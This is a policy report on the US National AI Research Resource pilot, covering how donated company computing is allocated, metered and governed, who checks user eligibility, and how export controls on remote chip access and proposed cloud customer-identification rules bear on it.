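# Company-Donated Computing in the US National AI Research Resource: Who Enforces the Access Rules, and Could the Records Support a Treaty?

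## What the NAIRR pilot is and how responsibility is divided

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot is a US government programme that gives researchers and teachers free use of computing, data, software and AI models. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds scientific research, has led it since January 2024. Some of the computing comes from public supercomputers, mostly at universities. The rest comes from companies and non-profits, including Microsoft, NVIDIA, Amazon and OpenAI, which give users access to their own machines or models. The programme picks the projects, and each machine's operator runs the work. This division affects how well anyone can enforce the rules and how far an outsider could trust the pilot's records.

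### Chips, hours, credits and operations

AI models need enormous amounts of simple arithmetic, most of which runs on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. A GPU-hour is one such chip in use for one hour. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of FLOP it uses. That total equals the number of GPU-hours multiplied by 3,600 seconds per hour, the chip's top speed in operations per second, and the fraction of that speed the program reaches. An NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip, has a top speed of about 10^15 operations per second in the number formats usual for training. At 40 per cent of that speed, it performs roughly 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in one GPU-hour. A badly tuned program on the same chip might perform only a quarter as many in the same time.

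A cloud credit measures computation even less directly. It is a dollar amount that a cloud company deducts from a user's bill, so the computation it buys depends on the company's prices and on how the user spends it. A $10,000 credit pays for 5,000 GPU-hours at $2 an hour, 2,500 at $4, and none if the user spends it on storage. Companies that sell access to finished models often charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. The pilot uses all of these units. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) tells applicants to state their needs in whichever unit suits the resource, whether GPU-hours, tokens, credits or dollars.

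The same slides list five public systems with a total of 1,360 H100-class chips. If all of them ran continuously for three months at the rate above, they would perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, far less than the largest commercial training runs. Many users share these systems, so no single project would get close to that total.

### From executive order to operations centre

Planning for the NAIRR began before the pilot, when NSF and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy convened a task force under the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 to study whether such a resource was feasible. According to NSF, the task force had 12 expert members, four each from government, universities and private organisations. One was a vice president at Google Cloud, so industry had a part in the planning. The task force delivered its final report in January 2023, and its options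 included a pilot running alongside the full build.

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe development and use of AI. One paragraph of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the NSF director 90 days to launch the pilot and required the director to identify both federal and private-sector resources for it, so company machines were part of the design from the start. The paragraph also called for "governance mechanisms" but did not specify any. NSF met the deadline, and FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support* described the pilot as a two-year proof of concept.

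President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), but the pilot continued. The governance page on the NAIRR Pilot website still defines the programme office's job by reference to the revoked order, though this seems to have had no practical effect.

The new administration then adopted the programme. In July 2025, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended working with leading technology companies through the pilot to widen researchers' access to private computing, and building a "lean and sustainable" operations capability. NSF issued a call for bids, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), in September 2025. A year later it awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which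 will run a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The pilot had been due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*, and is now becoming a permanent programme.

The new centre coordinates providers and supports users, but NSF will not pay it to buy or operate the machines researchers use. The call for bids allowed 24 months to transfer the pilot's functions to the centre, so if that timetable holds, the existing teams could still be handling some of them in 2028.

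Reported figures for the pilot's size vary by date and source. NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D* names the 10 other federal agencies and 25 non-government partners that joined NSF at launch. In March 2025, the University of Arizona's *NAIRR Pilot Meeting 2025* (2025) reported 12 agencies and 26 partners. By September 2025, NSF was reporting 14 other agencies, 28 partners, and more than 400 research teams and educators served in the first 18 months. In July 2026, NSF's web page listed 13 other agencies, 28 partners, over 600 research projects and 6,000 students.

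In September 2026, NSF reported over 800 research projects and "over 25" private-sector partners. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, counted about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states. Including educators probably explains part of the gap. The figure of 600 on the web page may have been out of date.

### Who governs the pilot

A steering committee heads the pilot. Its members represent the federal agencies that contribute resources, and it chooses the members of the Pilot Program Management Office, advises the office and reviews its work. The office, also made up of agency officials, does most of the governing. It recruits partners and writes the policies on how they take part and how the pilot allocates resources. It also uses grants or cooperative agreements (awards in which the agency stays closely involved) to fund the working groups that handle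 daily operations.

Of these three groups, the allocations group runs the online request system, organises proposal reviews and coordinates reports on each project's resource use. The portal group maintains the website where researchers find and apply for resources. The user experience group helps newcomers get started and fills gaps in the support that individual providers offer. Outside NSF, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy lead NAIRR Secure, the part of the pilot for research on sensitive data.

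Companies do not sit on the steering committee. NSF's call for bids defines a federal agency partner as one that is represented on the committee and has a say in strategic direction, and a private-sector partner only as an entity that contributes resources. Companies can share practices and give individual feedback in a separate partner forum, which they organise themselves and NSF attends. The arrangement looks lopsided if judged by the size of the gifts, since Microsoft, which pledged $20 million in cloud credits, does not qualify for a seat, while the Department of Agriculture, which offered its census of farms as a dataset, does.

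The committee's membership does not show who controls what, however. The call for bids defines a resource provider as the organisation, private or federally funded, that "operates or maintains" what the pilot offers. This covers both a university that runs a supercomputer on an NSF award and a company that runs its own cloud. The university depends on NSF's money, and NSF can attach terms to it, but a company that donates computing receives no grant that NSF could withhold.

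### The path of a request

Dahan and colleagues list training a model to detect disease in medical images as one example use. If a university laboratory wants to do this, its principal investigator, the researcher who answers for the project, writes a proposal of up to three pages and submits it through the pilot's website. The proposal gives the scientific goal, the computing needed and how the team arrived at that figure, any support the team will want, and the name and role of every member, including students. Some federal facilities restrict access, and teams applying to use them must also state members' citizenship.

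At least two peer reviewers then assess each proposal, in rounds held about once a month. They judge whether the project fits the pilot's priorities, the team is ready and competent, the method is feasible, and the request for computing is justified. They do not reassess the underlying science if another funder has already done so. Deems (2026), in *Leveraging National Supercomputing Resources for Research and Education*, reminds applicants that a resource proposal is not a research proposal. Some reviewers may work at participating sites. The NAIRR Pilot's 2024 instructions for the first call warned applicants to leave out proprietary information because staff from several of these sites would read the requests.

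A matching committee, with a representative from every resource provider, then assigns the selected proposals to machines. It can change the amount a team requested or move the project to a different resource.

The pilot notifies successful teams and publishes each principal investigator's name and details of the allocation, which is the amount of a resource granted to one project for a fixed period. Dahan and colleagues tell applicants to expect an answer within three months, while Deems, speaking in the same month, put review and processing at six to eight weeks. ACCESS, NSF's general programme for shared research computing, is much faster, and Deems says it approves most projects in about one business day. The pilot has a quicker route for small trials, which gives a decision within two weeks on up to three months' use of a single resource.

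Up to this point the programme makes the decisions, even if providers have had a say in them. The provider then takes over and spends one to three weeks arranging access with the team, while the user experience group offers help. If the laboratory has received time on a company's cloud, the company opens the accounts, runs the jobs and makes the first record of what the account used. The allocations group coordinates the reporting of these figures but does not measure usage itself.

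Finally, the researcher reports to the pilot on what the project achieved. In 2024 the rules called for updates of about two paragraphs after one month and after three, followed by a three-page final report. At that time, projects had six months to finish; they now have twelve. These reports are the researcher's own account of the work. The provider keeps a separate record of machine use for a different purpose.

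| Step | Who acts |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Principal investigator |
| Peer review | Reviewers, under procedures of the allocations group |
| Matching | Committee with a representative of every resource provider |
| Award notice and public listing | The pilot |
| Accounts and access | Resource provider and research team |
| Running the work and metering it | Resource provider |
| Progress and final reports | Principal investigator |

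This report uses the term "split authority" for this arrangement, in which one body grants access and others run the machines, observe use and can cut it off. It exists outside the pilot too. A hospital that has an outside laboratory process its samples divides responsibility in much the same way. Split authority works well enough as long as everyone follows the rules and nobody needs to prove it. Problems arise when a user breaks a condition that the programme set but only the company could notice, or when someone outside asks for proof of what the machines did.

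### Two questions

The domestic question is who enforces the pilot's rules on company-run machines. NSF can write a rule about acceptable research without being able to see the jobs that would break it. The company may see much more of what runs on its machines, but it applies its own terms of service and has no obvious duty to enforce the pilot's rules.

The international question is whether an arrangement like the pilot's, in which one party awards computing time and another measures its use, could produce records that rival governments would trust. It arises if states ever agree to limit AI computing, for instance by capping the size of training runs. A chip on loan to a university trains a model as well as the same chip in commercial use, and the pilot's own example uses include scaling up model training. If a treaty exempted research computing, a government could cheat by labeling forbidden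 work as research, and its rivals would know this.

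## What the companies contribute and what they keep control of

NSF lists the contributions of all its non-government partners together, but some contributions leave the company with far more control than others. Microsoft contributes credit toward cloud bills. NVIDIA has lent whole clusters and given software that public centres run on their own machines. A company's control depends mainly on who owns the machine, who holds the account and who can end the supply.

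### Kinds of contribution

With cloud credits, the company owns the machines, and the research team has an account with the company and decides what to rent and when. The company sets the size of the credit, its expiry date and the prices, so it can raise prices and reduce how much computing the credit buys. Non-profit operators also offer credits. The AI Alliance, a consortium that works with the pilot, describes a research cloud with about 270 NVIDIA GPUs that offers pilot users credits up to a maximum quota.

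Dedicated machine time means the company sets particular machines aside for one team, usually for weeks or months. On a shared supercomputer, a team's jobs compete with everyone else's, and the centre can't reconfigure the system for one project. In *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research*, Bruch (2024) quotes the centre's head of user services as saying that dedicated machines add uninterrupted runs and custom setups. The company still owns the machines, and the team loses them when the reservation ends.

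Some companies offer only access to a finished model, which they meter by the token. The research team can only send text to the model and get text back. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) shows applicants a sample request for 50 million input tokens and 75 million output tokens a month from OpenAI's GPT-4o. At the quoted prices of $5 and $15 per million, that comes to $1,375 a month, although the sample, which Michael and Middelkoop rate "excellent", gives $1,335. The company can close the account or retire the model, and if it retires the model, nobody may be able to repeat the experiment.

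A company that contributes software licences keeps the least control over computing, because the software can run on someone else's machines. NVIDIA, for example, promised licences to the national supercomputing centres. If NVIDIA let them lapse, the centres would lose the software, but they would still have the machines and decide who uses them.

NSF also uses public money to buy commercial cloud computing through CloudBank, a broker that opens researchers' accounts with cloud companies and tracks the spending. The machines belong to the same companies that donate credits, but here NSF pays for their use. NSF can end the supply by ending the funding, and the company can still suspend an account.

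NSF pays universities to buy and run supercomputers, and the Department of Energy has its own machines at national laboratories. On these publicly owned systems, the research team gets its account from the centre, and no donor can take the computing away. Dahan and colleagues list many public systems besides the five with H100-class chips, including 400 A100s (NVIDIA's previous generation) on the Delta machine and 360 more on Jetstream2. Public pledges can go out of date as well. NSF still lists the Department of Energy's offer of time on its Summit supercomputer, but the offer is missing from the January 2026 slides.

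The company that made a system does not necessarily control it. Cerebras, which makes unusually large AI chips, offers time on its own systems to the pilot. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center runs two Cerebras machines under the name Neocortex, and Argonne National Laboratory has another in its AI testbed. Cerebras could withdraw its own systems from the pilot at any time, but it could not withdraw Pittsburgh's or Argonne's.

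| Kind | Who owns the machine | Who gives the team its account | Who can end the supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud credits | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company |
| Dedicated machine time | Company, or a host it rents from | Company | Company |
| Model access by the token | Company, or a host it rents from | Model company | Model company |
| Software licence | Often a public centre or the user | Operator of the machine | Company, for the software only |
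| Cloud bought with public money | Cloud company | Broker, on the company's cloud | NSF by ending funds; company by suspending service |
| Public system | University or federal government | Computing centre | Funding agency or centre |

### What the main contributors promised

The contributions with a dollar value on NSF's July 2026 list total about $57 million, of which Microsoft and NVIDIA account for $50 million. The total excludes contributions from Amazon, Voltage Park and Anthropic, which put no price on theirs. The total also seems to reflect what customers would pay rather than what the gifts cost the companies. For instance, NVIDIA counts 1,000 software licences at $4,500 each, although an extra copy of software costs very little to supply.

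Microsoft's *National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (2025) describes $20 million in credits for Azure, the company's cloud. For large jobs, selected projects can request A100 GPUs connected by InfiniBand, a fast network that lets many machines work on one model. Microsoft prefers teams that can start immediately and keep the GPUs fully busy. For smaller jobs, it recommends single machines with up to four A100s or two H100s. The offer also includes models from the Azure OpenAI Service and from a catalogue of more than a thousand, but it excludes any that require a separate purchase through Azure Marketplace.

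NVIDIA's pledge is worth $30 million. A company spokesperson broke it down for FedTech's *When It Comes to Integrating AI Into Agencies' Work* (2024):

- $24 million for 1,000 node-months on DGX Cloud, NVIDIA's hosted AI platform
- $4.5 million for 1,000 software licences
- about $1.5 million for training courses, hackathons and workshops.

A node is one server, and a DGX node normally holds eight GPUs. A thousand node-months is therefore about 5.8 million GPU-hours, which NVIDIA valued at roughly $4.10 each. In June 2026 NVIDIA reported that researchers had received at least four nodes for at least a month. An award of that minimum size is 32 GPUs for a month, worth $96,000 at NVIDIA's valuation. The whole pledge would cover at most 250 such awards. Bruch mentions a "32-node cluster", which may be the whole pool or a mistake for 32 GPUs.

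In one of NVIDIA's examples, a single project used both private and public machines. A University of Michigan team developed a family of chemistry models on a 40-GPU DGX cluster that it received through the pilot, and used another 200,000 GPU-hours on Polaris, a public supercomputer at Argonne. Each machine's operator would have a record of only part of the work.

Donated machines can also cost public money. NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center a grant to support the pilot's DGX Cloud users, including by setting up systems and monitoring performance. NVIDIA's spokesperson told FedTech that the company also expected to benefit, because researchers would stretch its products in ways that would help improve them.

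Amazon promised credits for at least 20 research projects but gave no dollar figure. Google's entry on NSF's list covers licences for Colab (an online programming notebook), public resources from the data-science site Kaggle, and a copy of Google's Data Commons datasets, but no cloud credits. But the programme's slides list Google Cloud Platform among the cloud providers, so Google must have offered more at some point than NSF's list shows.

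Voltage Park, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, joined later and promised one million H100 GPU-hours. According to NSF, the company's staff also help match researchers to resources. The pilot's five public H100-class systems could together supply about a million GPU-hours in a month of running nonstop. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, that is roughly 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

OpenAI and Anthropic each offered access to models for particular purposes. OpenAI promised up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and effects on society. It also promised up to $250,000 in model access or ChatGPT accounts for research and teaching at historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions. Anthropic offered access to its Claude model to 10 researchers working on climate change. Its offer has no published limit on tokens, so it has no fixed size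 in dollars or computation.

### Pledges and deliveries

All these figures are pledges. NSF's list records what partners "committed" during the pilot phase, and most of its entries are still worded as offers. In January 2024 officials expected tens of millions of dollars from federal agencies and a similar amount from the private sector, according to Fierce Sensors' *NAIRR pilot gets $30M from Nvidia, $20M from Azure*. Neither NSF nor either of the two largest donors seems to have published how much of the private share reached researchers. Microsoft writes that it "has offered" $20 million. NVIDIA's 2026 account describes the minimum award and several projects but gives no total of node-months used.

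Someone could add up the allocations that the pilot publishes for each project to find the amount awarded on each company's machines. That total would be closer to what the company delivered than a pledge is, but it would include any credit that teams left unspent, and only the provider or broker would know how much that was.

### The paused resources

The clearest evidence that a company's contribution can stop is in the programme's slides. On 29 September 2025 Michael and Middelkoop listed NVIDIA DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud Platform under the heading "On Pause". Dahan and colleagues listed all three there again on 22 January 2026. Azure, Voltage Park and a group that the slides call "IBM & Partners" stayed on the active list. Neither presentation gives a reason for the pauses, and the programme does not appear to have published one since.

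NVIDIA had not shut down DGX Cloud as of November 2025, since the service terms it updated that month still cover it (NVIDIA, 2025). A 2024 copy of NVIDIA's general terms allowed the company to discontinue the service if it supplied something substantially similar. It is unclear whether that condition protects researchers using donated access.

The donated time may have run out. NVIDIA expected researchers to start in April 2024 at the earliest. To use up 1,000 node-months by September 2025, they would have needed about 59 nodes at a time, or roughly 15 projects of the minimum size running at once. That is plausible for a programme with hundreds of projects. Alternatively, the companies may have committed to a two-year pilot and been unwilling to take on twelve-month projects a few months before it was due to end.

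A third explanation is that the programme was moving commercial clouds to CloudBank. This fits Amazon and Google, because CloudBank offers both. It doesn't fit NVIDIA so well, and it doesn't explain why Azure, which is also on CloudBank, was never on the paused list.

In June 2026, *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot* (Atkins, Miller and Cuma, 2026) still named Amazon, Google and NVIDIA as partners, and so did NSF's list in July. But a company can be a partner without currently taking projects. NVIDIA described its own contribution in the past tense. Researchers could reach Amazon's and Google's clouds through CloudBank, but CloudBank's published list of clouds did not include NVIDIA's DGX Cloud. It is not public whether any of the three companies had resumed its donations by late 2026.

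### How CloudBank works

CloudBank has brokered commercial cloud services for researchers since August 2020. NSF award 2505560 funds its second phase, CloudBank 2, through a cooperative agreement with the University of California San Diego that runs from August 2025 to July 2030. The San Diego Supercomputer Center and the university's IT division lead the work, with partners at UC Berkeley and the University of Washington. NSF first committed $20 million, and by June 2026 the figure had reached $37.0 million, according to *Category I*, a page on the federal award tracker HigherGov.

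CloudBank Research, the service that ACCESS and NAIRR applicants request, went into production on 5 December 2025. ACCESS's *CloudBank Research* and its companion user guide describe how an award works:

1. The researcher applies through ACCESS or the NAIRR pilot and names the clouds the project needs.
2. The programme makes an award in dollars. A researcher who comes through ACCESS exchanges that programme's own credits for dollars.
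3. CloudBank's portal automatically creates accounts on the chosen clouds in the researcher's name. The choices are Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM Cloud and Microsoft Azure, and the researcher can add others from the list later.
4. The researcher decides which authorised team members may use each account. They sign in with their ACCESS credentials through federated login, which means that the cloud company accepts ACCESS's confirmation of who they are instead of issuing a separate password.
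5. The team starts, resizes and stops machines itself. CloudBank has no job queue and no time limit on runs.
6. CloudBank tracks the spending, deducts it from the award and sends automatic alerts. ACCESS's *CloudBank Cloud Resource Provider* describes these as notices at "key milestones".
7. CloudBank pays the cloud companies' monthly bills.

CloudBank opens the researcher's account and pays for it, so the cloud company no longer has a financial relationship with the researcher, but it still runs the machine and calculates the bill. A public supercomputer's scheduler receives each job before it runs. CloudBank has no such step, so its staff don't have to approve a run before it starts.

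The list of clouds has also changed since the award. When NSF announced CloudBank 2.0, it named NVIDIA's DGX Cloud alongside the other four. ACCESS's *CiDeR Resource Detail*, from September 2026, lists only those four, and in November ACCESS expected Oracle to be added next.

CloudBank awards are small. NSF expects to support about 500 projects a year for five years. If all $37 million went to cloud bills, the average would be just under $15,000 per project per year, and some of the money has to pay for staff, training and the portal. Clemson University tells its researchers that an entry-level "Explore" award through ACCESS is worth up to $10,000 a year. The smallest DGX Cloud award was worth more than six times CloudBank's average. ACCESS advises against using CloudBank for large-scale or GPU-intensive work because other ACCESS machines can do it more cheaply.

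UC San Diego will coordinate providers through its role in the new operations centre while also being a provider itself, since it runs two of the pilot's public machines, Expanse and Voyager. Through CloudBank, it is also the broker for four other providers.

### Is an Azure award through CloudBank a gift?

On its page, last changed in March 2026, Microsoft tells researchers who want Azure through the pilot to request CloudBank Research, and it still advertises the $20 million in donated credits. A team that follows the instructions will get an Azure account but may not be able to tell whether Microsoft or the taxpayer is paying for it.

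Most of the evidence suggests that CloudBank buys the computing it provides rather than receiving it as a donation. CloudBank pays the companies' bills, and the NSF award records no non-federal money. A stronger clue is that researchers can spend CloudBank dollars on any of the four clouds, whereas a Microsoft credit can't be spent at Google. To fund these awards with donations alone, CloudBank would need a donated pool from each company and a way to move awards between them.

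There is also some evidence for a gift. NSF described CloudBank 2.0 as "an interface for the contributions" of the pilot's private partners, so it evidently meant donated resources to pass through CloudBank. Microsoft could apply its credits to CloudBank's Azure bills, so a single allocation might be part gift and part purchase. The award record might not show this, because it tracks money committed to CloudBank rather than discounts on later bills. The most likely answer seems to be a purchase that Microsoft may be subsidising, though the public documents are inconclusive.

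Whether donated credits or public money paid for the Azure accounts matters most if Microsoft or NSF withdraws support. If Microsoft ended its support for the pilot and the accounts relied on donated credits, new awards would stop, and NSF could do little except ask Microsoft to reconsider. If public money paid for the accounts, Microsoft would have to turn away a paying customer, and CloudBank could offer the team Amazon or Google instead. A cut to NSF's budget would end purchased computing but leave the donations in place.

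A purchase also gives the public side some bargaining power, because a buyer can ask for particular records or for notice before a suspension and take its money elsewhere if the company refuses. CloudBank's bargaining power is probably modest, since $37 million over five years is a small account for any of these companies, but it is greater than NSF's power over a donor.

CloudBank pays for Azure, but Microsoft still runs and meters the machines. CloudBank can check the charges against the award, but it depends on Microsoft for the figures.

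## Eligibility: who may use the machines and who decides

To use a company's machines through the pilot, a researcher must first meet the programme's eligibility rule. The machine she requests may have its own rule, and the company that runs it may set further requirements for opening an account. The company must also follow export law, whatever the pilot decides. Most checks happen before the work starts, and many rely on what applicants declare about themselves.

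### The programme's rule

The pilot is open to US-based researchers and educators at US-based institutions. *NAIRR Program*, the call for proposals as posted by the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), lists the types of institution that qualify: academic institutions, non-profits, federal agencies and federally funded research centres, state, local and tribal agencies, and start-ups and small businesses with federal grants. The list leaves out large companies and start-ups without a federal grant, but Michael and Middelkoop told applicants in September 2025 that other organisations, including commercial ones, "may be eligible".

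The programme doesn't require US citizenship, except for what Dahan and colleagues call "a few resources". Their slides say every user must "perform work via an eligible organization physically based in the U.S." The organisation must therefore be in the country, but it is unclear whether the user must be too. The older wording, "US-based researchers", which Microsoft uses on its eligibility page, seems to cover the person as well. For courses, teachers and students must all be physically in the United States.

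Applicants support their claims with an institutional email address (the pilot rejects Gmail), the lead researcher's CV, details of related grants, and a list of team members with their titles, affiliations and roles. An institutional address is decent evidence that someone has belonged to a university, but weak evidence of where she lives or whether she still works at the university, since many universities let people keep their addresses after they leave. The instructions don't ask for a passport, an employment letter or proof that a grant is still running.

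They don't describe a second eligibility check after admission either. A team that wants more computing has to file a supplementary request, which gives the pilot a chance to check again, but a team that stays within its allocation might never be asked again who its members are.

Funding also informally limits who can use the machines. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the pilot supplies infrastructure but doesn't fund research, so it expects applicants to have funding already. A scientist without a grant can meet every formal condition and still struggle to staff a project.

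### What particular machines and companies add

Under the call, individual resources may have their own eligibility rules, which the pilot considers when it assigns projects. The clearest example is citizenship, which teams must state if they want to use restricted federal facilities. In 2024 the NAIRR Pilot also asked teams to declare any export-controlled code and any material under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover military technology. Teams make these declarations themselves. The restricted facility may then ask for documents, but a university centre without such restrictions has no obvious reason to.

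Companies can also apply their own account rules. Microsoft has standard terms for sponsored Azure credits, although it is unclear whether they cover the pilot's credits. Under those terms, Microsoft selects the customers and invites them by email, and each customer must be in a listed country. The list is much looser than the pilot's rule because it includes China, Hong Kong and most of the world, though not Russia, Iran or Cuba. The country requirement applies to the customer's location, which for a university account is the university's, and doesn't mention the nationality of the people who log in. Microsoft can ask a customer at any time to document how it is using the service.

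The company does even less of the checking on clouds that researchers reach through CloudBank, because it relies on the ACCESS login and on the lead researcher's choice of team members. In practice the lead researcher admits individuals, and she also has the most to lose if her team starts late.

| Where the check applies | What is at issue | Who checks | Evidence | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
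| Programme | US base, kind of institution, federal grant for a start-up | The pilot | Email address, CV, team list, grant details | None described |
| Restricted federal facility | Citizenship | Matching committee, then the facility | Team's declaration, plus whatever the facility requests | Up to the facility |
| Microsoft's sponsored credits, if the pilot uses those terms | Customer's country; Microsoft's own selection | Microsoft | Invitation and account details | Microsoft may ask about use at any time |
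| Cloud through CloudBank | Identity and team membership | ACCESS and the lead researcher | ACCESS login | Each login confirms identity, but not residence |

### The matching committee

Once reviewers approve a proposal, the matching committee assigns it to a machine. Every resource provider has a representative on the committee, so it includes staff from both companies and university centres. According to Michael and Middelkoop, the committee may change the amount of computing or the machine based on reviewers' suggestions or availability. According to the frequently asked questions, if the chosen machine is too full for a good proposal, the pilot will move the project to one with room.

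A company's opinion of the research is not one of these grounds. But the company's representative knows better than anyone else on the committee how much spare capacity its machines have, so the other members can't easily contradict her if she reports that they are full.

Applicants who ask only for government-funded resources can ask to be hidden from non-government partners, which implies that companies can normally see the proposals. This option could matter to a team whose unpublished idea a company might want to copy, or whose results might embarrass a company.

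The exception probably helps the second kind of team less than it seems to. Researchers who want to look for safety flaws in a company's model usually need access to that model, and if they request it through the pilot, they can't hide the request from the company. Even a hidden application becomes partly visible after the award, because the pilot's public listing includes the project's title and abstract. An applicant who uses the exception also gives up every company machine in the catalogue.

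### Deep Partnerships

In 2025 the pilot added a track called Deep Partnerships, for companies that want to work closely with a few selected projects. Its eligibility rules are similar to the usual ones. Project areas, duration, deadlines and the company's expectations of its partners vary by offer.

Microsoft's offer of August 2025 was by far the largest award described in the pilot's public documents. UCF's *New NAIRR Deep Partnership Opportunity with Microsoft Azure* (2025), a notice to researchers at the University of Central Florida, announced awards for up to three projects, each with as much as $3.5 million in Azure credits. Microsoft welcomed all proposals but was particularly interested in drug discovery, new materials and chip design. Teams would also get help from Microsoft's experts and access to Microsoft Discovery, its platform for research with AI agents. In return, they had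 to be ready to publish their results, share project assets where possible, and give follow-up interviews about their experience.

AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions* (2025), a notice from a health-research consortium, mentions $3.5 million without specifying that the amount is for each project. The Florida notice is probably right because it is more specific, and it would put the whole offer at up to $10.5 million. If those credits came out of Microsoft's $20 million pledge, three projects could have received more than half of it. Each could have received over 230 times the average CloudBank award. They had from 1 October 2025 to 15 June 2026 to spend the credits, while an ordinary project gets twelve months.

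Applications went through the pilot's website, but neither notice identifies who made the final choice. The Florida notice describes Microsoft as "seeking projects to engage with", which suggests that Microsoft had at least a large part in the decision.

### Advisers or gatekeepers?

The argument for calling the companies advisers is based on the ordinary track. Peer reviewers decide which proposals deserve support, and a company can't keep a project out of the pilot, because the committee can send it to another machine. On this view, a company's representative is there to say whether the work will run well on the company's hardware.

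This seems right for general computing. If Voltage Park had no room for a team that needs H100s, the team could use a public system and might lose only some time. It's less convincing when only one company can supply what the team needs. A project that studies Claude, for example, needs Anthropic. No published rule appears to oblige a provider to accept every project the committee sends it, and a provider could refuse one by not opening the account. How often companies have refused a match, if ever, is not public.

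On Deep Partnerships, the companies and the programme jointly decide who gets in. The programme hosts the offer and applies its own eligibility rule, but Microsoft picked its preferred subjects before anyone applied. With three places available, a preference for three subjects is close to a rule. Researchers with a good climate proposal were allowed to apply, but would have been unwise to count on a place. So a company has the most say over who gets in when its offer is large or when nobody else can supply the same thing.

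### Export controls and rented chips

Under the "deemed export" rule in US export controls, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, unless the person is a US permanent resident. A laboratory that works with controlled code therefore has to be careful about which students can read it.

Running a job on a controlled chip is different because the user gets the results but doesn't learn how to build the chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers these controls, concluded in January 2009 that they did not cover supplying computing capacity through a cloud, and reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS also did not count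 it as an export when a foreign person used software on a US server but could not download it. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could therefore often rent access to them.

BIS narrowed this gap in May 2025. According to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and trade risks, the bureau warned that cloud services used to train AI models for Chinese-headquartered parties might need a licence. The warning applied if the supplier knew of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

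A much broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing to restricted customers. A customer is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Data centres must investigate who owns and controls their customers.

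The duty continues after the chips arrive. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that a data centre can come under the rule later if it starts serving such customers above the threshold. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule is interim, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a rating that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 rates a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The largest of the pilot's public H100-class systems has 608 GPUs. At $4 per GPU-hour, even a $3.5 million Deep Partnership award would pay to run only about 140 GPUs continuously for its whole term.

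The rule probably has little direct effect on the pilot for two further reasons. First, it depends on where the customer is headquartered, and a Chinese student at an American university is working for an American institution. Second, it applies to chips moved to or within foreign countries. The text covers data centres "wherever located", but BIS's summary describes restrictions on overseas ones, and a chip in Texas that has never been exported doesn't seem to require a licence. Companies may still ask all their customers more questions, since they need to know who owns each one.

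Congress could go further by enacting the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS regulate remote access directly, with licences and penalties, instead of through the sale of chips. The House text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act*, defines remote access as access by a "foreign person" over a network from somewhere other than where the item is. The person doesn't have to be abroad, so the definition might cover a foreign student in Illinois who logs in to a machine in California. BIS would still have to write regulations before she needed permission.

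The Remote Access Security Act went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), and Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described it as still moving through Congress on 30 July. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* objects that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The bill does not appear to have become law since, and it will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027.

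A weaker proposal, the Cloud Security Act, followed in June, sponsored by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

### The customer-identification proposal

In January 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring companies that rent out computing to establish who their customers are, a duty similar to that of banks. It issued the proposal under a January 2021 executive order on malicious cyber activity and the 2023 AI executive order, which also launched the pilot.

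Each US provider would have to run a customer identification programme and make sure that its foreign resellers had one too. It would collect every customer's identity and verify the foreign ones. It would also report certain transactions involving large AI models that someone could use for cyberattacks, as Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) explains. (IaaS stands for infrastructure as a service, the trade's name for rented computing.)

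Comments on the proposal closed in April 2024, and as of late 2026 Commerce doesn't appear to have finalized or withdrawn it. President Trump's revocation of the 2023 order removed part of the proposal's legal basis. The proposal doesn't yet require cloud companies to check identities, though they may do so for their own reasons.

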